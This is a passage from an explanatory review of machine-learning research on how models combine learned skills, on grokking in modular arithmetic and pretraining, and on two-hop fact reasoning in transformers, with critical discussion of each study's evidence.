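| Supervised, with wrong guesses before the answer | 15% | 3% | 0% |

Reinforcement learning helped with longer puzzles, although the average fell to 9% with six numbers. The supervised comparison is rather weak because its written reasoning consisted of random wrong guesses followed by the right answer, which doesn't show the model how to find a solution.

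To test whether the model could produce new structures, the researchers removed all puzzles built on A ÷ B + C and the four-number puzzles that extended this pattern. After reinforcement learning on the remaining puzzles, the 1.5B model could produce the missing three-number pattern, and later the four-number ones. The researchers conclude that the model recombined parts it had learned elsewhere.

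I would expect some of that to be right, but the model may have had more help than the design suggests.

The numbers 6, 3 and 2 make 4 as 6 × 2 ÷ 3, but also as 6 ÷ 3 + 2, so a model can earn reward on a puzzle built on one pattern by using another that the researchers had removed. The model had surely seen expressions like A ÷ B + C in pretraining, too. The result shows that reinforcement learning can make a structure usable without puzzles designed for it, but not that the model invented the structure.

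Among puzzles of the same length, structure strongly affected accuracy. In 12 ÷ (5 − 6 ÷ 2), the model has to write "12 ÷" before it has written the complicated part. When the 1.5B model used patterns of this shape, with division last, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when the complicated part came first and 88% when the work was split evenly between the two sides. The 7B model's figures were 80%, 83% and 91%, so the larger model had less difficulty with this shape. A format that makes a model write part of its answer before working out the rest could cause similar trouble, even if the calculation is the same.

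### Learning from examples in the prompt

A prompt can also demonstrate skills without any further training. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models on nine combinations of simple tasks. In one of them, an asterisk before two words means "give the opposites" and a hash sign after them means "swap the order":

- "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand".
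- "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad".
- "* Rich Humble #" becomes "Proud Poor".

Adding examples of the single tasks to the prompt usually lowered accuracy on the combined tasks, although adding examples of the combined task itself helped. When the number of examples for each single task rose from 2 to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy on the combined tasks fell by 7.5 points. The models often performed only one of the two operations, and they performed an operation more often when the prompt contained more examples of it.

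The models seem to have matched the symbols rather than working out what the examples had in common. When the researchers replaced the symbols in the combined examples with unrelated ones, adding single-task examples made little difference. Written intermediate steps didn't reliably help either, because a model could apply an example to the wrong step. Performance improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote each single-task example as a combined example with a step marked as missing, which showed the model where each skill belonged.

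When a problem uses an unfamiliar notation, a prompt with a few examples of reading the notation and a few separate examples of ordinary sums may therefore work poorly. Examples that go all the way from the notation to the answer should work better.

### When one fragment can replace another

Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied how far a model can get by substituting one piece of text for another. Each problem has three tokens, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the answer t comes from two functions:

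b = f₁(x₁, x₂)

t = f₂(b, x₃)

The model sees only the tokens and the answer, never b. The functions are random tables, so the model can't use rules such as a + b = b + a. It can still generalize by substitution:

1. Suppose "A B" and "C D" both produce the same b. In training, "A B E" and "C D E" then have the same answer.
2. The token E is a shared context for the two fragments. If the fragments agree in k shared contexts and never disagree, the training data supports substituting one for the other with strength k.
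3. If training also includes "A B G", the model can infer the answer to "C D G" without having seen it.
4. The model can repeat such substitutions. The problems it can reach in this way from its training examples are called the coverage of the data.

Chang and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-2 design on 10,000 examples with 50 possible tokens. On problems outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training continued. The models learned problems inside the coverage faster when fragments shared more contexts. One shared context was rarely enough. With 5,000 examples, every test problem made from familiar parts was within the coverage at k = 1, which requires only one shared context, but the models needed about 20,000 examples to reach nearly perfect accuracy on these problems.

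They also proved how much data this kind of learning needs. For n possible tokens, and ignoring slowly growing factors, the number of examples has to grow as

n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The number of examples a model needs grows as a power of the number of tokens. The exponent is 2 when one shared context is enough and approaches 2.5 when the model needs many shared contexts. The measured exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires about 4.8 times as many examples. Models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters had similar exponents, which suggests that using a larger model doesn't remove the need for more data.

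With three functions in sequence, doubling the number of tokens required about six times as many examples, but only about 3.4 times as many when the models learned to write out the intermediate results. Writing out the steps splits a problem with several hidden stages into single-stage problems.

Substitution works much worse when a token affects the answer in two ways, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. In their test, x₂ helps determine b but also enters f₂ directly. "A B" and "C D" may then produce the same b but different answers, because their x₂ tokens, B and D, differ. The model can safely substitute one fragment for another only if both have the same x₂, so it learns a separate version of b for each value of x₂.

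The models didn't generalize fully in the usual training time, even when the training data included 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations of familiar parts. After 36,000 passes over the data, accuracy reached 96%, but the model still had no single representation of b. Writing b out helped but didn't solve the problem.

### What this implies for an unfamiliar format

Chang and colleagues didn't test formats, so applying their result to formats is an inference. Suppose a model could generalize only by substitution. To get from a sum in digits to one in Spanish, it would need intermediate cases that change one fragment at a time:

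- 44 + 22
- cuarenta y cuatro + 22
- cuarenta y cuatro más 22
- cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós

If digits only ever appeared with symbols, and Spanish number words only with other Spanish words, the two notations would never share a context. The model could practise addition in digits indefinitely without learning anything about addition in Spanish. Text that mixes the notations, such as a receipt that gives an amount in both words and digits, could connect them, so it might help more than the same quantity of text entirely in Spanish words.

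Path ambiguity could be a further obstacle when the answer has to be in the same notation as the question. "Cuarenta y cuatro" then affects both the sum and how the model has to write it. "44" adds the same amount, but the answer has to be "66" instead of "sesenta y seis", so the model might learn partly separate procedures for the two notations. This would fit the small overlap that de Varda and colleagues found between the circuits for digits and for Spanish words, though other explanations fit it too. One could test this by training one model to answer every sum in digits and another to answer in the notation of the question. If path ambiguity matters, the first model should share more of its circuit between notations than the second.

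Chang and colleagues suggest that, besides substitution, a real model could use a general property of a function, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition, or reuse one operation at several points in a problem. Ordinary arithmetic has such regularities, unlike their random tables. The lack of shared contexts therefore makes failure in a new format more likely, but not certain.

### The conditions for composition

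Models combined separately learned skills most reliably when they could write down the result of one step before starting the next. They could also combine skills without writing out the steps, but only after practice combining those same skills or training on many overlapping examples.

Writing out steps isn't enough if the model doesn't use them to combine its skills. Yuan and colleagues' model still failed on most pairs of operations after more practice on single operations, but it improved when training rewarded it for solving pairs. This kind of training must also use problems easy enough for some attempts to succeed, or start with worked examples. Models could then solve new combinations, but their accuracy usually fell as the number of steps grew.

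For formats, this favours training on a varied sample of complete problems in each notation over separate drills in reading and calculation.

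## What is grokking, and what does it produce?

A model may fail in a new format because it has memorised cases instead of learning general skills that it can combine. Grokking is a rise in accuracy on unseen cases that comes late in training. Experiments on it show when further training can lead such a model to learn a rule.

### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables. One table was addition modulo 97, in which numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so 90 + 10 gives 3. This table has 97 rows and 97 columns, or 9,409 sums. The researchers trained the model on a random part of a table and tested it on the rest.

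Every number was a single token, as were the operation and the equals sign. The model never saw digits, so nothing in the input showed that 44 comes after 43. The model had two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

The best-known run trained a model on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the hidden half barely rose above chance until about step 100,000, so stopping at step 10,000 would have suggested that the model could only memorise. It took close to a million steps for accuracy on the hidden half to become nearly perfect.

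Such long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the model to generalize. For one operation, combining rearrangements of five objects, when training used between about 25% and 30% of the table, each percentage point less data increased the typical time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Five points less would therefore multiply it by five to eight. With much larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen cases rose roughly together.

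Longer training didn't always work. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no model generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Weight decay, which constantly pulls a model's parameters towards zero, helped most. It more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a model learns. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted the training sums quickly and generalized after about 10,000 passes over them. By then it was adding numbers by adding angles:

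1. The model places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle exactly k times. The model uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two numbers with the standard identities for adding angles:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

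3. For every possible answer c, it calculates how close c is to the sum on each circle:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. It adds the results from the five circles and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The correct remainder gives a cosine of 1 on every circle. Subtracting 113 doesn't need a separate step, because a shift of 113 is a whole number of turns around each circle.

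Take 100 + 50, which is 150, or 37 modulo 113. On the circle with k = 14, each unit is 44.6 degrees. Leaving out whole turns, 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°, so their sum is at 210.3°. The first identity gives its cosine:

(−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) ≈ −0.864

The number 37 is also at 210.3°. These are the scores for 37 and two wrong answers, with equal weight for each circle (the trained model weights them somewhat differently):

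| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The numbers 45 and 37 are almost at the same point on the first circle, because eight steps of 44.6° come to almost a full turn. They are farther apart on the other circles, which is why the model needs several.

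The evidence for this algorithm is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the model's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the model much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better.

Not every model learns the same algorithm, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) finds no such circle in its small model, which has about 12,000 parameters. It also reports that three striking effects seen in single training runs disappeared in repeat runs from other random starting points.

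### What happens before accuracy jumps

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could follow the algorithm's development. They removed those frequencies from the output at different points in training and checked how much worse the model did on its training sums. The more it relied on the circles, the more this should hurt. They found three phases:

- Up to pass 1,400, the model memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies.
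- From pass 1,400 to 9,400, it relied on them more and more, but its error on unseen sums hardly changed.
- From pass 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen sums jumped.

So the model had built the general circuit while its test scores still looked like those of pure memorisation. Similarly, a model that fails in a new format could already have a general circuit that its score doesn't reveal. But checking this way requires knowing the final algorithm, and researchers don't know it for most of what a large model does.

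### Why the general circuit wins

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Both give the right answers in training. Weight decay decides between them by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖ measures the size of the model's parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. A model that already gets every training answer right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger parameters. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small parameters, so training with weight decay gradually shifts towards the more efficient circuit.

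On this account, the delay occurs when the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two simple lookup tables. Performance on unseen cases never improved when the general table was less efficient, and it improved without a delay when both tables were equally quick to learn.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit must store each additional case, whereas a general one already handles it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that to reach a certain level of confidence, the general circuit needs 20 units of parameter size however much data there is, while the memorising circuit needs one unit per 100 cases. The two are equally efficient at 2,000 cases, the critical dataset size. With less data the memorising circuit is more efficient, and with more data the general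 one is.

Varma and colleagues tested several predictions of the theory on addition modulo 113:

- **Cost.** They trained models on random answers, which can only be memorised. Larger training sets required larger parameters for the same confidence. Models that used the general algorithm needed no such increase.
- **Ungrokking.** They took a model that had learned the full table and continued training it on a small part. If that part was small enough, the model lost the rule and its test accuracy fell almost to zero. The fall was abrupt at a certain amount of data, and the strength of weight decay didn't affect the outcome, both as predicted.
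- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient and might coexist. The researchers ran 200 models with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy. One of them reached 83%.

Ungrokking is the most convincing of these results. Models often forget old material when they learn something new, but that can't explain ungrokking, because the model had nothing new to learn. Semi-grokking is weaker evidence because the theory allowed it without requiring it, and some of those models might have generalized fully with more training.

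If the theory is right, "train for longer" is good advice only above the critical size. Below it, longer training favours memorisation.

### A rival account of the delay

The theory relies on weight decay, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues didn't use any. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that training tends to produce efficient circuits even without weight decay, though the tendency is weaker.

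*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens during training once the model answers every training example correctly. The model can then lower its loss by multiplying all its output scores by a constant greater than 1. If two possible answers have scores of 3 and 1, doubling both raises the probability of the first from 88% to 98% without changing the answer. Prieto and colleagues found that this scaling dominates the rest of training, so the model makes little progress in learning the rule.

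The scores can eventually grow so far apart that the computer rounds the smaller ones away. For example, in standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a hundred-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. When this rounding happens, the calculated loss is zero, much of the training signal disappears, and learning can stop before the model generalizes.

The researchers tested both parts of this account. When they used a different way of turning scores into probabilities that avoids the rounding problem, models grokked without weight decay in settings where they would otherwise only have memorized. The parameters grew while these models generalized, so shrinking parameters can't be necessary for grokking. When the researchers instead removed the scaling component from each training update, models generalized without the usual delay.

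The two accounts may be compatible. Varma and colleagues explain why the model ends up using the general circuit, but not why that circuit develops slowly, and useless scaling could be one reason. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) proposes another, which is that a model first fits its data while barely changing its internal features, and only later learns better ones.

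Researchers can often create or remove the delay, so a long delay is not a necessary stage in learning a rule. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on the small mathematical tables. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the right training settings can lengthen or remove the delay in ridge regression, a simple statistical method.

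Whether a model groks also depends on how the input represents numbers. Prieto and colleagues normally represented each number as a list of 113 digits, with a single 1 and the rest zeros. When they gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead, accuracy on seen and unseen sums rose together. They argue that the shorter codes make memorising harder. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, caused grokking by adding irrelevant information to the input. The same sums can therefore produce grokking in one representation and ordinary learning in another, although each model was trained and tested in a single representation.

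### New sums in a familiar format

The hidden sums in these experiments use the same tokens and layout as the training sums. In the experiment by Nanda and colleagues, each number appeared first in about 34 training sums and second in about 34, so only the pairings in the test were new. Grokking on these tables is therefore evidence of generalization to unseen cases, but the experiments don't directly test generalization to unseen formats.

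The way the algorithm works suggests that it wouldn't carry over to a new notation by itself, though these experiments didn't test a second notation. The model gets its sines and cosines by looking up the token for each number. If we added the word "hundred" to the trained model as a new token, its stored values would be random at first, so it would have no useful position on the circles. Further training would have to move it to the position of the token 100 on all five circles, which is 140.2° on the first. The rule for adding angles could stay the same.

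A phrase such as "cuarenta y cuatro" would be harder still, because the model would have to combine several tokens into one number. In training, every number was a single token in one of two fixed positions.

A token's position on the circles also depends on the operation, so a model trained on multiplication arranges the same tokens differently from one trained on addition. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97, leaving out zero, are the same table with the symbols renamed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that models trained on modular multiplication turn it into addition by treating each number as a power. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 from 2⁰ to 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3. To multiply 2 by 4, the model can add their exponents, 1 and 2, to get 2³, which is 3.

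The same algorithm can also develop from a very different input. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures of numbers, with one fixed picture per number in the setting analysed. The model grokked, and it represented the pictures with the same kind of repeating waves. But it had trained on those pictures, so it learned the rule in that format rather than transferring it from another.

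If a large model has learned to map several notations onto the same internal quantities, it could apply one rule to all of them. That would fit the partly shared circuits that de Varda and colleagues found for digits and number words.

### Grokking in the pretraining of large models

Grokking is harder to look for in a large language model, because pretraining doesn't separate training cases from test cases. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. OLMoE trained on most of its text about once.

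Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed close to its final value. They compared memorisation with benchmark scores in mathematics, programming, common sense and specialist knowledge. The model memorised different texts at different times, and its scores typically began to improve steadily only after it had memorised enough of them. Mathematics and programming required many more memorised texts than the other two fields. Li and colleagues conclude that a single, model-wide grokking event can't be found in this kind of pretraining, but that smaller ones occur at different times for different groups of data.

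Some of this pattern follows from how the researchers formed the groups. They grouped training texts by when the loss settled, and benchmark questions by when the answers became consistently correct. Accuracy on each group of questions was therefore bound to rise around the time used to define that group. They then matched text groups to question groups by similarity of content, and only the lag between matched groups could have turned out differently.

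The term "memorised" is also doubtful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have a low loss on a text it has never seen because it has learned from similar ones, so part of what they count as memorisation may already be generalisation.

The evidence from inside the model is more interesting. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, related texts increasingly took similar routes through the experts, so the model was still changing how it processed them. The similarity of routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.93 to 0.98 in absolute value, but these correlations were calculated from at most ten saved versions of the model. Strong correlations are also to be expected, because many quantities change steadily during training.

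In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) criticise that study for having no separate set of unseen cases and for fine-tuning the model before testing it. They used grammar to build a closer equivalent of the original experiment. They give a model two sentences, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert", and it passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and split the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase (here "Paula references" or "Paula reference") occurred word for word in the training text.

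For five types of grammatical rule, the models reached 80% accuracy on phrases from the training text 100 to 900 steps earlier than on phrases that weren't in it, out of 2,000 steps. The benchmark has 67 types, but the models learned most of them too early or not well enough to measure a lag. A sixth type was suitable but showed no lag. Randomly splitting the phrases into groups of the same sizes didn't reproduce the lags.

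However, the lag may partly reflect how common the words are rather than a change from memorising phrases to knowing the rule, and the random splits don't rule this out. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, which models learn sooner. A phrase also counted as seen if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if only after the model had begun to get it right.

Even at face value, this effect is much milder than the original one. Accuracy on the two groups rose a few hundred steps apart, whereas the division model had perfect training accuracy for tens of thousands of steps while failing on almost all unseen cases. Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue of grokking, which seems about right. The unseen phrases were ordinary English in the usual layout, so this experiment too tested new cases rather than new formats.

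### Models that see most text once

The division model had about 4,700 training cases. If it used the researchers' usual batch size of 512, it trained on each case roughly 110,000 times in a million steps. A large language model trains on most of its text once or a few times, so it has far less opportunity to memorise a case completely and then keep training on it.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) trained small transformers to predict repeated stretches in sequences of random tokens. The loss dropped suddenly during training when the supply of new sequences was unlimited, and the model grokked when it had only 512 training sequences. A model can therefore improve suddenly without repeated data, but the long period in which it does well on old cases and badly on new ones requires a limited set of cases to memorise.

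Something similar may happen in larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal computation, describes fact-recall circuits that formed while performance was flat, shortly before it improved. But it says no study has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to large-scale pretraining. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that grokking outside small mathematical datasets appears only when researchers start training with artificially large parameters. The grammar results came later and don't depend on large starting parameters, though they show a weaker effect.

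Training language models on repeated data brings them closer to the conditions of the original grokking experiments. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), the performance of models trained on reused text rose, declined and then rose again. The paper calls this reminiscent of grokking but leaves the connection as a question for further work.

The theory of a critical size may be most relevant to large models when a format is rare, although nobody has shown that it applies there. A training corpus may contain plenty of sums in digits but very few in Italian words. If those few are below the critical size, the theory predicts that repeating them will only strengthen memorisation, and that the model needs more distinct sums to generalise. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models loosely fit this prediction, since training on varied versions of a biography helped where repeating a single version didn't.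 The parallel is limited because no general rule links an invented person to a birthday, so the model had to memorise the facts in either case.

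## Does a grokked rule carry over to new presentations?

The modular-addition experiments tested models on new sums in a familiar notation, so they don't show whether a grokked rule would also work in an unfamiliar one. Some people who follow this research believe a model can reason generally about a problem only if it has grokked it, because grokking means learning the rules that produce the answers. If they are right, a grokked rule should carry over to new notations, and a model that can add in digits but not in Spanish words hasn't grokked addition yet.

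The grokking explanation could be true by definition. If "grokked" just means "has learned the general rule", then any failure means the model hadn't grokked the rule, and no result could count against the explanation. We can test it only if grokking means what Power and colleagues observed, a late rise in accuracy on unseen cases. A model that shows this rise but can't apply the rule to other things it knows would then count against the explanation, as would a model that learns the rule without any delay.

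### Two facts in sequence

Most of the relevant experiments use two-hop queries, which require a model to use two stored facts in sequence. For example, a model learns that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, and then has to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without first writing "Michelle". Michelle is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two facts.

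Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small transformers with eight layers on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 relations, each leading to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 facts. Every entity and relation was a single token. The researchers divided the facts into two groups:

- **Combined facts (95%).** The model saw each of these facts alone, and also saw many two-hop queries that joined two of them.
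- **Isolated facts (5%).** The model saw each of these facts alone, but never as part of a two-hop query.

In the main run, the model answered over 99% of its training examples correctly by about step 14,000. Its accuracy on new pairings of combined facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but it became almost perfect with about 50 times as many steps. On queries that joined two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

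The model grokked two-hop queries in the ordinary sense, but it couldn't apply what it had learned to facts it could recall individually. This is strong evidence that grokking doesn't guarantee a general rule.

### How many combinations the model needs

The speed of grokking depended on the ratio

φ = two-hop queries in training / combined facts

The main run used a ratio of 7.2, and higher ratios led to faster generalization. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new pairings before it had finished fitting its training data, so it learned to chain the facts without the usual delay. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio made no qualitative difference.

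Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data matters more than its size. Each combined fact leads to an entity that has, on average, 19 combined facts of its own, so about 19 two-hop queries are possible for every combined fact. A ratio of 7.2 two-hop training queries per combined fact therefore covers about 38% of the possible queries, and a ratio of 18 covers about 95%. The same ratio covers the same share in a larger world.

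They explain the effect by comparing how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorises everything must store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. A model that chains facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. If the number of entities doubles, both totals double, so chaining keeps the same relative advantage.

They present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size, but it can also be read as an extension. In modular addition, the general circuit stays the same size however many sums the model sees, whereas here it grows with the number of facts. The count is only a rough guide. It favours chaining once the ratio exceeds about 1, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, read the same results as showing a threshold of about 5.4.

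### Following a query through the layers

To find out why isolated facts failed, Wang and colleagues used two methods. One, the logit lens, treats the activity in a middle layer as if it were the final output and reads off the most probable token. The other is activation patching, with the activity copied from a slightly different query. For "Barack, wife, born in", the trained model works like this:

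1. At the position of "wife", the lower layers look up the first fact. By layer 5, the activity there represents Michelle.
2. At the position of "born in", the lower layers keep the relation for later use.
3. The upper layers combine Michelle with "born in", look up the second fact and produce 1964.

The model therefore needs Michelle's year of birth in its upper layers, as well as in its lower layers to answer the direct question "Michelle, born in". Each layer of a standard transformer has its own parameters, so the model has to store the fact twice. Training encourages the model to store the upper copy only if some two-hop query uses the fact as its second step.

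If Michelle's year of birth is an isolated fact, only the lower layers contain it. The model works out that Barack's wife is Michelle only after those layers, too late to look up the year there. The first half of the process works normally on isolated facts. The researchers found that layer 5 still represents the correct bridge entity and the second relation, so the failure comes afterwards.

### Why comparison succeeded

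The same kind of model did much better at comparing two entities. The researchers used 1,000 entities with 20 attributes, such as age, and again kept 10% of the facts out of all the combined queries. If Anna is 30 and Ben is 40, the model has to answer "younger" when given "age, Anna, Ben".

The lower layers look up 30 at Anna's position and 40 at Ben's, and the upper layers compare the two numbers. The model can do both lookups at the same time in the lower layers, which also contain the isolated facts, so it needs no second copy of them. Accuracy again rose late in training, but this time on isolated facts as well.

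In a harder version of this task, the training data left out the ages of some entities and gave only comparisons between them and others. To compare two such entities, the model had to link them through two entities with known ages. The grokked model got 99.3% right, and it had inferred most of the missing ages although it wasn't trained to do so. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with thousands of facts in the prompt, scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. The comparison is hardly fair, since the small model had trained on the facts at length and the two large models are now old. But it does show that a grokked model can do much more with its facts than recall them.

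Grokking occurred in both tasks, but the learned rule extended to isolated facts only in the comparison task. Where a learned rule will work therefore depends on where the model stores its knowledge and when it needs it, as well as on whether the model has grokked the task.

### Which position fails

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation more closely by placing isolated facts in only one position at a time. They used the same artificial world and a ratio of 7.2, and trained a standard eight-layer model for 3.5 million steps. They also trained a looped model, in which the bottom four layers and the top four share parameters. A looped model can look up a fact in its upper layers even if it learned it only in its lower ones.

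| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Combined | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Combined | Over 80% | 97% |
| Combined | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% |

The standard model fails only when the second fact is isolated, as the account by Wang and colleagues predicts. They had also found that sharing layers helps, though accuracy rose much more slowly on isolated facts than on new pairings. The size of the benefit is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues give lower figures for the looped model in an appendix, about 80% when the first fact is isolated and 60% when both are.

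Practice on single facts never teaches the upper layers to look anything up. When the model answers "Michelle, born in", its lower layers find 1964, and the upper layers only have to turn that into an output. In the paper's experiments, blocking the upper layers' access to "Michelle" hardly affected accuracy on such questions. On two-hop queries, blocking the same layers from reading the bridge entity reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

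If this is the cause, teaching the upper layers the isolated facts directly should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues did this by feeding those layers pairs of internal states, such as those for "Michelle" and "born in", and training them to produce the answer. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of query that had failed, although the model still hadn't seen any two-hop query with an isolated fact. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the failure largely went away.

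Another remedy is to let the model write down the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in the same artificial world where training on written steps raised accuracy to nearly 100%, even with two isolated facts. Once "Michelle" is in the text, the model can treat the second question as an ordinary single-fact question and start again from the first layer.

### One representation for several descriptions

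Another of their experiments comes closer to the question of format. Michelle is the answer to both "Barack, wife" and "Malia, mother". If the model represents her the same way in both cases, swapping the two representations should not change the answer to a two-hop query.

Early in training, such swaps usually made the model fail. They began to work as accuracy on new pairings rose, at first only with representations from combined facts. Later they also worked with representations from isolated facts, at about the same time as accuracy rose on queries with an isolated first fact. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes because it learns to represent an entity the same way regardless of which query leads to it.

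A model would need something similar to treat "44" and "forty-four" as the same number. The parallel isn't exact, because "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" require different facts, whereas the two numerals differ only in notation. The model had also seen all of these descriptions in training.

A shared representation isn't enough if the next stage can't use it. At layer 5, the standard model represents Michelle correctly, but not in the form it uses for the word "Michelle" in the input. The similarity between the two forms (0 means unrelated, 1 means the same direction) was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. The looped model can therefore process its own intermediate result almost as if it were part of the input.

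Pretrained models seem to have a related problem. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) proposes that they sometimes find the bridge entity only after the layers that hold the second fact. In its experiments, copying the late representation back into an earlier layer often let the model answer correctly. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to small models trained on synthetic data, although experiments on pretrained models can't control which facts the models have seen together.

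### Lines that seem to teach nothing

Another way to connect the two facts is to change the training data. In *Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models only on single facts, so every two-hop query in the test was a new kind of problem. The models failed completely. When the researchers added training lines that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Michelle" followed by "Michelle", the models began to answer two-hop queries.

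They explain this with a simplified model in which each token in the query gives every possible answer a score, and the model adds the scores up. Training provides three kinds of line:

- "Barack, wife" leads to Michelle.
- "Michelle, born in" leads to 1964.
- "Michelle" leads to Michelle.

Because of the last two lines, the token "Michelle" has to raise the scores of both Michelle and 1964 as answers. "Barack" has to raise the score of Michelle. Training tends to find solutions in which tokens share as much of their structure as possible, so "Barack" also comes to raise the score of 1964. When "born in" then raises the scores of all the years, 1964 gets the highest score. Without the identity line, nothing connects the effect of "Barack" on Michelle's score with the effect of "Michelle" on 1964's score.

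Lin and colleagues prove that, in this simplified model, the right answer always beats every other answer when identity lines are included and always loses when they aren't. The proof relies partly on assumptions they took from numerical experiments. It also covers only the simplest kind of world, in which each starting entity leads to one final answer. In that world, the model can answer by linking Barack directly to 1964, without using the relation "wife".

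When each starting entity led to several possible final answers, accuracy fell in both the simplified model and a standard transformer. Stronger weight decay or smaller initial parameters restored much of the lost accuracy. Both changes also made the representation of "Barack, wife" more like that of Michelle, so these models seem to have come closer to real two-step reasoning.

The lines did not significantly help pretrained models that the researchers fine-tuned on real facts. Lin and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining already provides something equivalent, since models learn to repeat and restate text. As evidence, they report that when a prompt left out the middle relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of", models still strongly favoured the city where the novel's author was born. That could also mean that the models link the novel directly to the city without reasoning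 about the author.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that identity lines are necessary for two-hop reasoning in a simplified setting. They can't be necessary in general, because Zhang and colleagues' looped model combined isolated facts without them. They may still be relevant to formats, since Ma and colleagues used similar lines against the reversal curse.

### Real facts are much sparser

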